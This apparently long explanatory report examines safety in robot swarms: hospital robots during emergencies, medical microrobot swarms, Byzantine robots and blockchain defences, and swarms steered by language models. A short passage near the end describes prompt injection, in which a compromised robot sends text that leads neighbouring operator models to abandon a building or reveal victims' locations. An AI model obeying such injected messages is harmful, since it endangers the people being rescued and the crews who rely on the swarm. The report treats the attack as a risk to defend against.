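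In the hospital's 2020 presentation, a robot's typical response to a fire alarm or a "code blue" (the call for a team to treat a patient in cardiac arrest) is to "find a nearby parking spot". Whether this clears the corridor in time depends on how far the team and the robot have to travel. A team that is 60 metres away and runs at 3 metres a second arrives in 20 seconds. If parking bays are 30 metres apart, a robot may have to drive 15 metres to reach one, which takes 15 seconds at 1 metre a second. That leaves five seconds for the alarm to reach the robot and for the robot to react. With bays 50 metres apart, the drive could take 25 seconds, so some robots would still be in the way even if they started at once.

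A long negotiation would use up those five seconds. The parking order can also cause a conflict that Open-RMF has handled badly. In *RMF Traffic occasionally fails to manage multiple robots* (2022), mxgrey explains that the system was not expected to negotiate successfully when several robots had the same destination at once. This would happen if three robots all chose the nearest bay. It would be safer to assign each robot its own bay for each stretch of corridor before the alarm sounds.

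Open-RMF can connect "read-only" fleets, which report their positions but do not accept its commands. OSRF allows at most one such fleet in a shared space, because two would make deadlock almost impossible to avoid. Even one is a problem in a code blue, because Open-RMF cannot direct its robots out of the way, so staff have to know which robots they must move by hand.

Even a robot parked against a wall can block emergency equipment mounted there, and manufacturers leave hospitals partly responsible for preventing this. MiR's *In case of fire* recommends a contingency plan so that robots do not fail or stop in front of emergency exits, fire extinguishers or defibrillators.

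Lifts need their own emergency procedure. At a library that uses the same traffic software, the fire alarm is wired directly to the lift. TRL-RMF's *Lift and Doors Integration* describes how, when the alarm sounds, the lift leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor, keeps its doors open and ignores further requests. The lift maker Otis told The Robot Report that it can notify robot systems when a lift goes into fire service or a medical team takes it over.

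If a team on the fourth floor takes over a lift while a robot is riding it from the second floor to the sixth, the doors open on a robot that fills half the space. The robot has to leave through the doorway where the team is waiting with a stretcher. A hospital could avoid this by keeping one lift free of robots at all times, but deliveries would take longer.

TRL-RMF's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook*, written for the library project, adds emergency scenarios and randomised tests to the four basic scenarios that robot suppliers must pass. A hospital should do the same and also run drills in the real building. It could time a stretcher's journey, as in the test of a lost network, but with robots in the lifts and only one robot disconnected. As with the test fires, the hospital would need 59 successes in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 95%.

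### Steering particles with magnets

Medical microrobots are mostly particles or tiny structures that doctors would inject to carry a drug, heat a tumour or break up a clot. In the common magnetic designs, the particles contain a material such as iron oxide, and magnets outside the body move them. An uneven field pulls the particles towards its stronger side. A rotating field makes them spin, and clusters of spinning particles can roll along the wall of a blood vessel. The operator can also change the field to stretch the cluster or pack it together.

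The group moves better than one particle would. The magnetic pull on a particle of radius $r$ grows with its volume, while the drag from the fluid grows only with its radius, so the speed is

$$v \propto \frac{r^3}{r} = r^2.$$

A compact cluster ten times as wide as a single particle therefore moves about a hundred times as fast in the same field.

Doctors can follow such a cluster with ultrasound, X-rays or magnetic resonance imaging. Bone and air block ultrasound, X-rays expose the patient to radiation, and a magnetic resonance scanner's strong field interferes with separate steering magnets. All three methods show the cluster as a patch or a cloud and cannot pick out single particles. If 1% of a billion particles drift away, ten million are elsewhere in the body, and the image may look the same.

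The operator disperses the cluster by switching off the field or changing it to shake the particles apart. Many designs use particles that keep almost no magnetism without a field, so blood flow can separate them. A clump that stays together could block a small vessel. The dispersed particles remain in the body. *Nanomedicine for cancer patient‐centered care* reports that how they spread and how the body gets rid of them depends heavily on their physical and chemical properties, and notes a continuing debate about their short-term and long-term effects on health.

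Magnetic swarms have little autonomy. One field acts on all the particles, and the operator usually cannot stop one individually. They are swarm-like in that attraction between neighbours holds the group together, but a person or computer outside the patient makes the decisions. They are more centrally directed than the robots at Changi, which plan their own routes around obstacles. A fault in the field generator affects every particle at once, so a safety case has to treat it as a common-cause failure.

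ecancer's *Microrobotic swarms for cancer therapy* reports that research is still largely confined to small animals. Dense tissue around tumours also keeps swarms out, and one proposed remedy is magnetically engineered bacteria, which can swim by themselves as well as follow a field. These would have more autonomy than plain particles, but doctors would be injecting living organisms.

Results in small animals are weak evidence that steering will work in people, because people are bigger and the target can be farther from the magnet. Far enough from a magnet, its field falls with the cube of the distance, and the gradient that pulls the particles falls with the fourth power. If the target is 20 centimetres from the magnet instead of 5, the field is 64 times weaker and the gradient 256 times weaker. The equipment must make up this difference, which is why ecancer lists human-scale steering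 systems among the urgent needs.

### What a trillion particles could do wrong

In the scenario in the risk assessment by Winfield and colleagues, doctors give people at risk of cancer a single injection of particles, which then watch for cancer cells for years and kill any they meet. Nobody steers the particles, with magnets or otherwise, so they would be a swarm in the full sense. But they would be very simple. *Swarms can be rational* describes such devices as following chemical gradients and reactions without foresight, so designers would have to build the medical goal into the chemistry.

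Winfield and colleagues say a single particle may have a negligible effect, and they expect most harm to come from trillions of particles interacting. They require that the swarm do no harm when there is no cancer, including indirectly through the immune system, and that it kill enough cancer cells to work while sparing healthy ones. They rate the likelihood of physical harm to the patient as high.

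Even a tiny error rate adds up. If a trillion particles each have a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly attacking a healthy cell, the expected number of wrong attacks is

$$10^{12} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{6}.$$

Developers need to know where the particles' errors occur as well as how many there are. Losing a million cells to such errors may be harmless, because an adult has tens of trillions and replaces millions every second. But the heart's natural pacemaker depends on perhaps ten thousand specialised cells, and a small share of those million errors could destroy it if the particles gathered there.

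They also have to say what "one in a million" refers to. If it is the chance of an error over a particle's whole life, the swarm makes a million errors in total. If it is the chance of an error each time a particle meets a cell, and each particle meets a thousand cells a day, the swarm makes a billion errors a day.

An error rate of one in a million per particle can describe two quite different risks. If the particles err independently, almost every patient suffers between 997,000 and 1,003,000 wrong attacks, and doctors would see any effect in the first few people treated. The errors could instead all fall on one person in a million, whose healthy cells have the same surface marker as the cancer and are attacked by every particle. The error rate averaged over all patients would still be one in a million, but that person would probably die and the other 999,999 would be unharmed.

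Cooperation between particles can add a further danger. A particle that finds cancer might release a chemical that calls others, so a false alarm would spread. If each wrong attack sets off $m$ further ones on average, a million original errors lead to a total of

$$\frac{10^6}{1-m},$$

provided that $m$ is below 1. With $m = 0.4$, the total is about 1.7 million. Suppose a doctor then doubles the dose. There are now two million original errors, and because the particles are twice as close together, $m$ may double to 0.8. The total rises to ten million, six times as many as before. At three times the original dose, $m$ is 1.2 and the errors keep multiplying until the particles or the healthy cells within reach run out.

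A patient whose body clears particles slowly could reach the same concentration from an ordinary dose. The chemical signal that lets the swarm attack a tumour in large numbers would then harm that patient.

### "Stop and clear" and the right to withdraw

To keep some control, Winfield and colleagues propose a marker that shows whether the swarm is killing cancer cells or healthy ones, and a "stop and clear" signal that a clinician can send if something goes wrong or when the treatment is complete. They do not specify a chemical or physical mechanism for either.

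Such a signal would have to work almost perfectly. If 99.9% of a trillion particles respond, a billion stay active. The signal also has to reach every tissue where particles may be, including the brain and the core of a tumour, where the blood supply is poor. Stopping the particles is much faster than clearing them from the body. If the body removes half of the remaining particles every week, about a thousand of the original trillion are left after thirty weeks. The particles must stay inactive until they are removed, and the liver or kidneys must tolerate the particles they clear.

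The patient's consent depends on the same signal. Someone in an ordinary drug trial can withdraw by no longer taking the pills. A woman who accepts the swarm at 40 may want to become pregnant at 43, learn of a new side effect at 50 and develop dementia at 75. Winfield and colleagues suggest "dynamic consent", in which patients can review and change their decision over time. Asking her again is pointless if the particles cannot be removed. If she develops dementia, someone else would have to decide for her, so she should say in advance who that is and what she would want.

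Monitoring also creates a conflict between privacy and safety. The paper considers letting the swarm work without any visible feedback to reduce surveillance of patients, but a doctor who sees no readings cannot know when to send the stop signal. Frequent readings, however, cause false alarms. A monthly test that wrongly reports harm 0.1% of the time would give about one patient in five a false alarm over twenty years. As on fire watch, a second, different check would prevent most unnecessary removals, but the false alarm would still frighten patients.

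### What clinical trials can miss

Winfield and colleagues rely on clinical trials to check physical harm, toxicity and whether the treatment deserves patients' trust. Trials are well suited to some of this, such as finding a tolerable dose, revealing common side effects and showing whether tumours shrink. *Recent Trends of the Bio-Inspired Nanoparticles in Cancer Theranostics* lists several early trials of ordinary cancer nanoparticles with such aims, including a phase 1 study to find the highest tolerable dose of a hafnium oxide particle in prostate cancer.

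However, early trials often treat only a few people at each dose. If a dose seriously harms one patient in ten, there is a 73% chance that none of three patients will be seriously harmed. For most drugs, raising the dose carefully makes up for this because side effects increase gradually. With particles that signal to each other, a dose only slightly higher than a harmless one could be dangerous. Investigators could treat one patient at a time, raise the dose in small steps and wait long enough between patients for a chain of errors to show.

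Larger trials can still miss rare harm. If the swarm kills one person in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it kills no one in a trial of 3,000 patients. If a million people receive the treatment, about a hundred would die. Trials also often exclude people with poor kidney or liver function, who may clear particles most slowly, so the results may not apply to those at greatest risk.

Delayed harm is harder to detect, because a two-year trial cannot reveal damage that appears after eight years, however many patients it enrols. And if a treated patient develops cancer after six years, doctors cannot tell from that case alone whether the swarm caused it or failed to prevent it. Answering that requires an untreated group for comparison and a register that follows both groups for decades.

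These concerns are more pressing because the swarm is used for prevention. If five in every hundred people treated would otherwise have developed cancer, the other 95 bear the risk of treatment with no cancer to prevent. A risk that a dying patient might accept may be far too high for those 95.

### First trials in people, and whether the product is a drug or a device

In *Co-creating ethical horizons*, a University of Bristol policy briefing, Swana, Ives and Hauert make recommendations for trials of the particles, which they call "collective nanosystems". The briefing comes from an ongoing PhD project that held interviews, focus groups and public events with patients, carers, healthcare workers, researchers and regulators, among others. It recommends a mechanism that can safely neutralise the particles and remove them from the body, and a consent process that explains how they may adapt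 and what remains uncertain. It also recommends guidelines on trials that use computer models.

Researchers could use such models to test thousands of doses and particle designs before injecting anyone. But the models can miss the same risks that a trial misses. A model based on average patients will show them doing well but may miss harm to others, so researchers would have to include slow clearance, unusual cell markers and a stop signal that only partly works.

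The people consulted had different priorities. Cancer patients were open to the treatment and weighed its risks against family responsibilities and quality of life. Healthcare workers and researchers worried that too much regulation could stifle innovation, while regulators recognised that the swarms would be hard to regulate. Other people may think differently, according to the briefing. Healthy people offered a preventive swarm could well be among them, because they have less to gain than somebody who already has cancer.

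Winfield and colleagues recommend exploring a new framework for regulating these products. Existing European and American rules distinguish drugs from devices mainly by how a product achieves its main effect. A particle that releases a medicine works as a drug, while one that burns the tumour when heated by a magnetic field works physically, which suggests it is a device. A swarm could do both, and its particles might also switch from one to the other during treatment.

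Whether a microrobot swarm is classed as a drug or a device affects which questions regulators ask first. Drug trials concentrate on dose, side effects and how the body clears a substance, whereas device reviews focus more on engineering faults, software and user error. A magnetically steered swarm that carries a drug needs both kinds of evidence, because the steering determines the dose each part of the body receives. Suppose the steering normally brings 80% of the drug to the tumour. If the magnets fail just after the injection, the rest of the body may receive nearly all of the drug instead of 20%, about five times the usual exposure. The first trials would have to use a dose that patients could survive even if this happened.

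## Robots that send false information: experiments on collective decisions

Robots in a swarm act on one another's reports, so a robot that sends false ones can mislead healthy neighbours. The e-puck with dead motors misled its group by accident when its signal drew the others backwards. An intruder who took control of a robot could choose the most harmful message to send. Researchers in Brussels have spent years testing how many such robots a swarm can withstand. In most of their experiments, robots drive over black and white floor tiles and must agree on what share is white. A rescue service might use the same method to estimate how much of a site is contaminated.

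### How one robot can spoil an average

Suppose ten robots explore a site after a chemical spill and test the ground for contamination. One finds it in 50% of its samples and another in 70%, because they have sampled different areas. At regular intervals, each robot replaces its figure with the average of its own and those it receives from other robots. After enough rounds, all ten hold nearly the same figure, although none has explored the whole site.

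Now suppose one robot's sensor is stuck at zero and the robot never updates its value. The other nine start with an average of 60%, and every robot hears all the others. After one round, the nine hold $(9 \times 60 + 0)/10 = 54\%$. After $t$ rounds they hold

$$60 \times 0.9^t,$$

which is about 29% after seven rounds, 7% after twenty and less than 1% after 44. By then the nine agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer, and a supervisor might take their agreement for good evidence.

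Fresh readings help, but not as much as one might expect. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2020), in *Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms*, simulated robots that average their neighbours' estimates with a new reading of their own every 45 seconds. In the example, the estimate $x$ then stops falling when

$$x = \frac{60 + 8x + 0}{10},$$

which gives 30%. One stuck robot halves the answer, and a bigger swarm would not change this. With a hundred robots the equation becomes $x = (60 + 98x + 0)/100$, and the answer is still 30%, because the extra robots mostly pass on estimates that the stuck robot has already pulled down. The harm was smaller in the simulations, where robots could exchange estimates only within 50 centimetres. Even so, one false robot among 20 typically added more than 10 percentage points to the others' error.

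### Byzantine robots, Sybil attacks and the agreement bound

Researchers call a robot Byzantine if it sends wrong or inconsistent information, whether through a fault or through malice. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in which the generals of a Byzantine army have to agree on a plan even though some are traitors. A Byzantine robot may report one thing to some neighbours and the opposite to others. In a Sybil attack, one robot poses as many robots and so gets many votes.

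The classic result on such groups is that $n$ members can reach agreement despite $f$ Byzantine ones only if

$$n \geq 3f + 1.$$

A group of ten robots can tolerate three that send false information or don't reply. Because three may never reply, the group has to decide once it has seven replies. The three missing robots may be working ones with a bad radio link, and three of the seven replies may be false, but the other four are true and still form a majority. With nine robots, the group would have to decide on six replies, which could split three against three.

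The bound assumes that every robot can reach every other and knows who sent each message. Fewer honest robots are enough if messages always arrive on time and nobody can forge a signature, but if messages can be delayed without limit, the group needs $3f+1$ members even with signatures. Membership also has to be fixed, because $f$ counts identities, not machines. If one of ten robots poses as five, the group appears to have 14 members and can tolerate four false ones, but it has five.

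Agreement does not make the answer true. If smoke blinds every camera, ten honest robots can agree that a room is empty.

A simple defence against false reports is to ignore extreme values. In one method tested in the 2020 simulations, each robot discarded up to two of the highest and two of the lowest values it received. This worked against a few Byzantine robots, but the error grew quickly once more than three of the 20 robots were Byzantine. A single robot carrying out a Sybil attack defeated the method.

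### A shared ledger

The Brussels group's alternative is a blockchain, a shared ledger that every robot keeps a copy of. Robots add entries in blocks, and each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changes to old entries are easy to detect. The ledger also holds a "smart contract", a program that every robot runs in the same way on the same entries.

Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo (2018), in *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology*, tested a blockchain contract with 20 simulated robots that had to decide whether black or white tiles were more common. The floor was 66% white, and up to nine Byzantine robots always voted black. The contract recorded which opinion each robot should hold after the latest round and blacklisted any robot that voted for the other colour. Under two of three voting rules, the honest robots did better than chance for almost every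 number of Byzantine robots. Without the blockchain, a few Byzantine robots pushed the honest robots below chance.

The third rule failed because it let robots keep their opinion unless another robot reported stronger evidence. The Byzantine robots always claimed the strongest evidence possible, so they never had to change their opinion and the contract detected no inconsistency.

This blacklist catches robots that disobey the contract, whether or not the information they send is false. An honest robot would also be blacklisted if it stuck to its own observation after the contract had assigned it the other colour. The paper reports no false accusations, but its honest robots were programmed always to comply.

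### Paying to report

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, replaced the blacklist with a deposit on each report and tested this on up to 24 real robots. A robot pays 40 tokens to submit its estimate. All robots get a small income at first, but payments soon become rare. Once the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it averages them. From the next round on, it rejects any estimate too far from the current average. Robots whose estimates it accepts get their deposits back plus an equal share of the rejected robots' deposits. If the contract accepts 13 of 16 estimates, the three rejected robots lose 120 tokens in total and the other 13 gain about nine each. A robot that keeps sending outliers runs out of tokens and can hardly report any more.

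The charge also limits Sybil attacks, because an invented identity has no tokens to pay it. In the 2020 simulations, where robots earned tokens by computing blocks, an attacker could not flood the ledger with reports.

In the 2023 experiment, the floor was 25% white. With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. When nine of the 24 robots were Byzantine and all reported 0%, the median error stayed below 2.2 points, whereas a plain average would have been off by about nine points. Results were similar in simulation when the Byzantine robots sent random values, and when the swarm grew to 120 robots with a quarter of them Byzantine. The ledger used about a quarter of the small onboard computer's processing capacity and grew to 74 megabytes in ten hours with 120 robots.

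These results are good, but the task was easy. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that a single robot could estimate the share of white tiles. They did only five runs with real robots for each setting, and the contract was written for this one problem. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) describe earlier research as proofs of concept tailored to particular tasks and propose a more general framework.

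### Why the first average matters

The contract compares every later report with an average that included the false ones. If the false reports move that first average far enough, the contract starts rejecting reports from honest robots. The 2023 manuscript gives the largest accepted difference from the average as 20 percentage points, but a later paper with three of the same authors gives it as 10. The results fit 10 better, because with nine of 24 robots reporting 0%, the first average is about 15.6%, and a limit of 20 would have let the false reports through.

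The table assumes that each robot contributes one report to the first average and that honest robots report the true value.

| False reports | True share | First average | Distance of honest reports | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 24 robots report 0% | 25% | 15.6% | 9.4 points | 10 points |
| 10 of 24 robots report 0% | 25% | 14.6% | 10.4 points | 10 points |
| 4 of 24 robots report 100% | 25% | 37.5% | 12.5 points | 10 points |
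| 7 of 20 robots report 0% | 75% | 48.8% | 26.3 points | 20 points |

The 2023 experiment with nine Byzantine robots was just inside the limit. In the other three cases, the contract would reject every report and the estimate would freeze at a wrong value. Real readings vary, so in practice the contract would still accept some honest reports. The last row uses the settings of a 2020 simulation by Strobel and colleagues, in which the mean error was about 20 points with seven Byzantine robots. None of the attacks in the 2023 experiment resembled the third row, where only a sixth of the robots send false values but those values are much further from the truth.

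In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in simulation. They started with eight robots, half of them Byzantine, and then added only honest ones. The swarm never recovered, because the contract rejected the newcomers' correct reports.

### Attackers who stay inside the limit

The contract is public, so an attacker can learn the limit and stay just inside it. Zakir and colleagues simulated Byzantine robots that always report nine points below the current average. If a share $s$ of the robots does this and the rest report the truth, the average settles

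$$\frac{9s}{1-s}$$

points too low. That is 3 points if a quarter of the robots are Byzantine, 4.5 if a third are and 9 if half are. Slightly above half, the honest reports fall outside the limit and the attackers can drag the average down as far as they like.

As a remedy, Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots first submit a digital fingerprint of their estimate and reveal the estimate only when enough fingerprints are in. An attacker then cannot adjust its report to match the others' or change it afterwards. It could still aim just below the last published average, so the remedy works best when that average is also secret or out of date.

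Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote each other out instead. About every eight minutes, each robot lists suspects by its own private method, and any robot on at least half the lists has to leave. New robots may join, but they cannot vote until the contract has accepted a certain number of their estimates. The researchers compared thresholds of one and ten estimates.

The hardest test began with 12 honest robots. Pairs of Byzantine robots joined at set times, and two more joined whenever a robot was removed. With the threshold at ten, the Byzantine share reached as much as 80% but fell below a third by the end. With the threshold at one, newcomers soon voted out honest robots, and at times the whole swarm was Byzantine. Recovery was easier than it would be in the field because no new Byzantine robots joined in the last 15 minutes of a run. The team also ran each of four configurations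 once with real robots, and the numbers changed in a similar way.

The robots treat senders of three or more nearly identical reports as suspects, because such reports may come from attackers working together. But honest robots' reports also become alike as their estimates improve, so honest robots become suspects too. In simulations where half the newcomers were Byzantine, the swarm removed many honest robots along with the Byzantine ones. Removing too many robots can stop the ledger, because it needs a majority of its authorised robots to add blocks.

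### Split groups and slow answers

The same majority rule causes problems when a swarm splits. If 24 robots are searching a building and a collapsed staircase cuts off nine of them in the basement, those nine are too few to update the ledger. Anything they find stays off the shared record until one of them gets back into range. Strobel and colleagues warn that an attacker could also exploit a split to gain control of a relative majority. They suggest using drones to carry messages between the groups.

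Short separations between robots did little harm in the 2023 experiment. Eight robots moved in an arena of 3.6 square metres with a communication range of 10 centimetres. Each was usually out of contact with all the others, yet the swarm still reached an accurate estimate. A rescue team may not be able to wait for such an estimate. New blocks came at least 15 seconds apart, and the 2018 robots waited about 102 seconds before relying on an entry. The approaching helicopter in the wildfire example would cover more than five kilometres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest leaving urgent decisions to the individual robots.

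According to the 2023 paper, no consensus method works when most participants are attackers, even on a perfect network. The ledger needs only an honest majority, instead of the more than two thirds required by the classic bound, because it provides a weaker guarantee in which recent entries may still be replaced.

### Does a rescue service or hospital need a ledger?

Blockchains were designed for participants who do not trust each other, but a fire service owns all its drones. It can load a list of approved digital keys before take-off so that each drone ignores messages without a valid signature. This stops a Sybil attack without tokens. Strobel and colleagues object that drawing up such a list creates a single point of failure and that no robot can join later. These limits are probably acceptable for drones that leave from one fire station, but they are a bigger problem at a large disaster,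 where several services and volunteers bring their own drones.

Neither method protects against a stolen robot, because its messages carry a valid signature. The service has to cancel the robot's key, and the cancellation has to reach every drone, including those out of range. The drones also share the smart contract, so an error in it is a common-cause failure.

In a hospital fleet, an attacker would gain more by taking over the server that directs the robots than by sending false votes. One intruder on that server could use properly signed orders to send thirty robots into the same corridor. Protecting staff accounts, installing security updates and separating the robots' network from the visitors' Wi-Fi would therefore take priority over any voting scheme.

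### The outvoted survivor

Every defence described here treats disagreement as a sign of error, but in a rescue the robot that disagrees may be right. Suppose ten robots search a collapsed building, and one detects tapping under a slab while the other nine report nobody. Averaging the reports gives 10%, a majority vote gives "no survivor", and a filter rejects the tenth robot's report and takes its deposit. If this happens several times, the others may vote that robot out of the swarm.

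The 2020 simulations contain a mild version of this. When Strobel and colleagues put all the black tiles on one side of the floor, honest robots there reported 0% white, just as the Byzantine robots did. Even without Byzantine robots, both defences did worse than plain averaging, because they could not distinguish unusual honest readings from false ones. Strobel and colleagues also warn that if the colours suddenly changed, the contract might reject every new reading. A gas leak that starts halfway through a search could have the same effect, and the first robot to detect it would lose its tokens.

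Voting suits the tile task because every robot samples the same floor. A survivor is in one place, and seven robots that never went near the slab know nothing about it. Suppose only two others did, and neither heard anything. Before the search, there was a 2% chance of a survivor at that spot. The robots detect 60% of survivors and raise a false alarm at 1% of empty spots. If their errors are independent, the odds of a survivor are

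$$\frac{0.02}{0.98} \times \frac{0.6}{0.01} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.99}\right)^2 \approx 0.2,$$

or a chance of about one in six. The robot has been outvoted two to one, but most rescue crews would want to check the slab.

With the single report alone, the chance of a survivor is 55% if no robot is compromised. It falls to about 18% if one robot in twenty may be compromised and always reports survivors. An attacker could also exhaust rescuers by sending them from one empty spot to the next.

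A better rule is for a lone report to prompt a second check, preferably by a robot with a different sensor or a person who listens to the recording. Tokens could still help if robots got their deposit back when a check confirmed the report, instead of when the other robots agreed. If each robot were allowed three unconfirmed reports and each check took two minutes, a robot sending false reports could waste six minutes of the swarm's time. Checks can also miss people, so an unconfirmed report should stay on the rescuers' map even after the robot has used up its allowance.

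A compromised robot may also send the opposite false report, marking strips it never visited as searched. This keeps other robots away, as the fogged lens did, so random rechecks are again the main defence. If the swarm rechecks one strip in ten and the robot has falsely reported twenty, there is still a 12% chance that none of those twenty is rechecked.

Developers should test whether a swarm's filter keeps true reports as well as whether it rejects false ones. For the first test, they can hide a dummy that only one robot is able to detect and count how often that robot's report reaches a person. For the second, they can repeat the search with a robot that invents survivors or marks unsearched strips as clear. A filter that passes only the second test may discard a true report of a survivor because only one robot made it.

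## Search robots steered by language models: changing behaviour during a mission

A robot that detects something unusual, such as tapping under a slab, can respond only in ways its engineers prepared. If it reaches a staircase and has no climbing routine, it has to turn back, even if a survivor is calling from the next floor. In *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, Volker Strobel, Marco Dorigo and Mario Fritz propose that robots use foundation models to write the missing routine themselves. Foundation models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text, images or video. The most common kind is the large language model, which processes and generates text.

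### Models as designers and operators

The proposal gives the models two roles. Before or during the mission, a "designer" writes programs for the robots from a sketch or a description in ordinary language. An "operator" runs on each robot while it works. The robot's software puts sensor readings and messages from other robots into a prompt, then converts the model's answer into a command, such as to drive to a given point.

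Suppose a rescue service has approved thirty small robots to map gas leaks in the streets after an earthquake, and one of them films a collapsed building. Its operator model could infer that people may be trapped, message the other robots and divide up a search for victims, although nobody programmed the robots to search for them. Inside, a robot reaches a staircase. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz illustrate what happens next with a loose bolt, and the steps would be much the same for stairs. The operator model calls a stair-climbing function that the robot doesn't have, so the call fails. The designer model writes the function, sends it to the other robots and switches off their random wandering. The operator model then repeats the call, and the robots climb the stairs.

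The stair routine changes how the robots reach their goal, while the search for victims gives them a new one. A robot that drives over rubble may make it collapse onto people underneath, which is more serious than losing a minute to a wrong turn in the street. Tests for gas mapping would not have covered this hazard.

In *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) had already tried parts of this in a simulator with the language model GPT-4o. In one demonstration, robots surveyed a field for crops and weeds, and their prompt gave them "the autonomy to make your own ethical decisions". When the researchers disabled the wheels, the fault that had turned e-pucks into anchors, the robots detected it because their coordinates had stopped changing. They also flagged a robot that reported only weeds, and asked for human help when they found an injured person. The same prompt worked for all these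 anomalies without describing any of them. But these were single demonstrations with no success rates, and the simulator supplied the words "injured person" as a sensor reading, whereas a real robot would have to recognise the person in a camera image, even if only a dusty hand was visible.

### Why earlier tests no longer apply

Code written during a mission has not been through the earlier tests, and Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz acknowledge that humans do not inspect it directly either. They also warn that foundation models are typically not trained on how one robot's rules affect the group, which is the micro-macro problem again.

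For example, the new routine might tell each robot to wait until the stairs are free and then climb them, which takes 40 seconds. This works for one robot, but thirty robots would need 20 minutes, and firefighters carrying a casualty down at any point in that time would find a robot on the stairs.

This swarm would also copy new code to every robot at once, whereas a hospital can first try an update on three robots for a week. A mistake in the code would therefore become a common-cause failure. If the swarm has split, the two halves may write different routines. Robots from the basement might keep left on the stairs while those from upstairs keep right, and they would meet head-on. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz suggest identical prompts, less random model output or a vote on the next action, though robots that have lost contact cannot vote together.

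Rewriting a swarm's code during a mission can remove code the swarm needs. Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025), in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, simulated 25 ground robots and nine drones that had to move forward in formation but had no code for avoiding obstacles. When robots got stuck, the lead robot sent its sensor data to the language model DeepSeek R1 with a request to improve the code. The swarm completed the mission in 17 of 20 trials. In the other three, the new code removed the mechanism for detecting stuck robots, and the swarm left some behind.

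That code might have passed a test that checked only whether robots could get round an obstacle. In a rescue, the missing part could be the rule that a robot stops when it touches a person. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that may change and code that must stay fixed.

A language model may also call a function that does not exist, such as one that moves an arm the robot does not have. Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz consider such mistakes relatively easy to detect because they usually cause an error. In the staircase example, however, the same kind of error prompts the designer model to write new code. The software therefore has to distinguish a skill the robot does not yet have code for from one its body could never perform.

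Operator models also make messages between robots more dangerous. A false message could shift an estimate in the floor-tile experiments, but an attacker could try prompt injection against an operator model, sending text that the model mistakes for an instruction. A compromised robot might tell its neighbours to abandon the building or ask them where the victims are.

### Checking new code on the spot

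Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz propose checking new code for syntax errors, unwanted behaviour and security weaknesses. A computer can check syntax in moments and compare the code with a catalogue of known weaknesses, but it is much harder to find out what the code will make the robots do as a group.

The robots could simulate the new program on their own computers. The program would need 59 successful runs in a row to meet the standard suggested for the test fires. If each run lasts two minutes and one onboard computer can simulate the group in real time, this would take almost two hours. Thirty robots could share the runs and finish in four minutes if their radio links hold and their batteries have power to spare.

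The same computers may also have to run the language model. Strobel and colleagues got 10 to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) per second from TinyLlama, a very small model, on a Raspberry Pi 5 computer. At that speed, a 600-token program would take about a minute to write, and a model that small would probably write it badly. Newer hardware and models should reduce both problems.

The simulator's realism is harder to improve. Engineers built the simulator before the mission, so it may not include the situation that made new code necessary. For example, if it has only intact stairs, 59 perfect runs provide no evidence about how the new code would handle a loose step.

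A person or a program also has to judge the simulated runs. In an informal test in 2024, GPT-4o wrongly described a video of robots wandering at random as flocking. Current models are probably better at this, but it is safer to use measurements where they exist, such as whether every robot reached the top and how long the stairs were blocked.

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz also suggest probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a given state, such as two robots colliding on a landing. It can find rare combinations that simulated runs miss. But it is hard to apply to thirty robots because the number of possible states grows very quickly as robots are added (state explosion). It also needs figures that nobody has measured, such as how often a wheel slips on a broken step. An onboard computer could probably prove a simpler property, for instance that a program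 never orders a speed above 0.5 metres per second, but this would not show that thirty robots leave room for a stretcher.

Their compromise is a template, a routine prepared before the mission, with a few settings that the model can change. A stair template might have settings for speed, spacing and step height. Five values for each setting give 125 combinations, and testing each combination 59 times takes 7,375 runs. A fourth setting with five values would raise the total to 36,875 runs. Developers can split the runs across many computers and repeat some on real stairs. In the field, the robot only has to keep its settings within the tested range, which takes hardly any time or computing power.

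A template cannot help with something nobody foresaw, but the developer of a search robot can easily foresee stairs. This example is therefore a better argument for more thorough preparation than for writing code during a mission in a damaged building.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested models that write programs, choose between existing behaviours or control robots directly. *GenSwarm* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write and review programs before deployment. *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) let a model choose where each robot should look for items. The system in *EgoSwarm* (2026) learned to handle objects partly from demonstrations by groups of people. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to control simulated agents that could see only the squares around them.

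| Experiment | Task and group | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Ten simulated group tasks, such as flocking and exploration | o1-mini | 81% success in 1,000 trials |
| Zhu and colleagues | 34 simulated robots getting past obstacles | DeepSeek R1 | 17 of 20 trials succeeded |
| Li and colleagues | 4 to 10 simulated robots collecting items | GPT-5-mini | Collected more than a conventional program in 33 of 36 set-ups |
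| *EgoSwarm* | Three tasks in which robots handle objects together | Model trained partly on human demonstrations | 80%, 73% and 63% success, with 30 trials each |
| Ruan and colleagues | Five tasks on a grid, with 8 to 16 agents in tests of group size | 13 models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 | Large differences between models and tasks |

The language models in the table all came out before September 2025, so these results probably understate what newer ones can do. The failures that Ruan and colleagues found are still worth testing for. Agents crowded into traffic jams, formed small groups that shared nothing with the rest, and forgot places they had seen more than a few moves earlier. Adding agents helped them push a heavy object but made them worse at collecting food, probably because of congestion.

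Success rates of around 80% are too low for a rescue swarm that repeatedly changes its own code, though they are impressive for programs written from a short instruction. If each change succeeds 85% of the time, as in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and the changes are independent, five consecutive changes will all succeed only 44% of the time. That experiment had only 20 trials, so the true success rate per change could be anywhere between about 62% and 97%.

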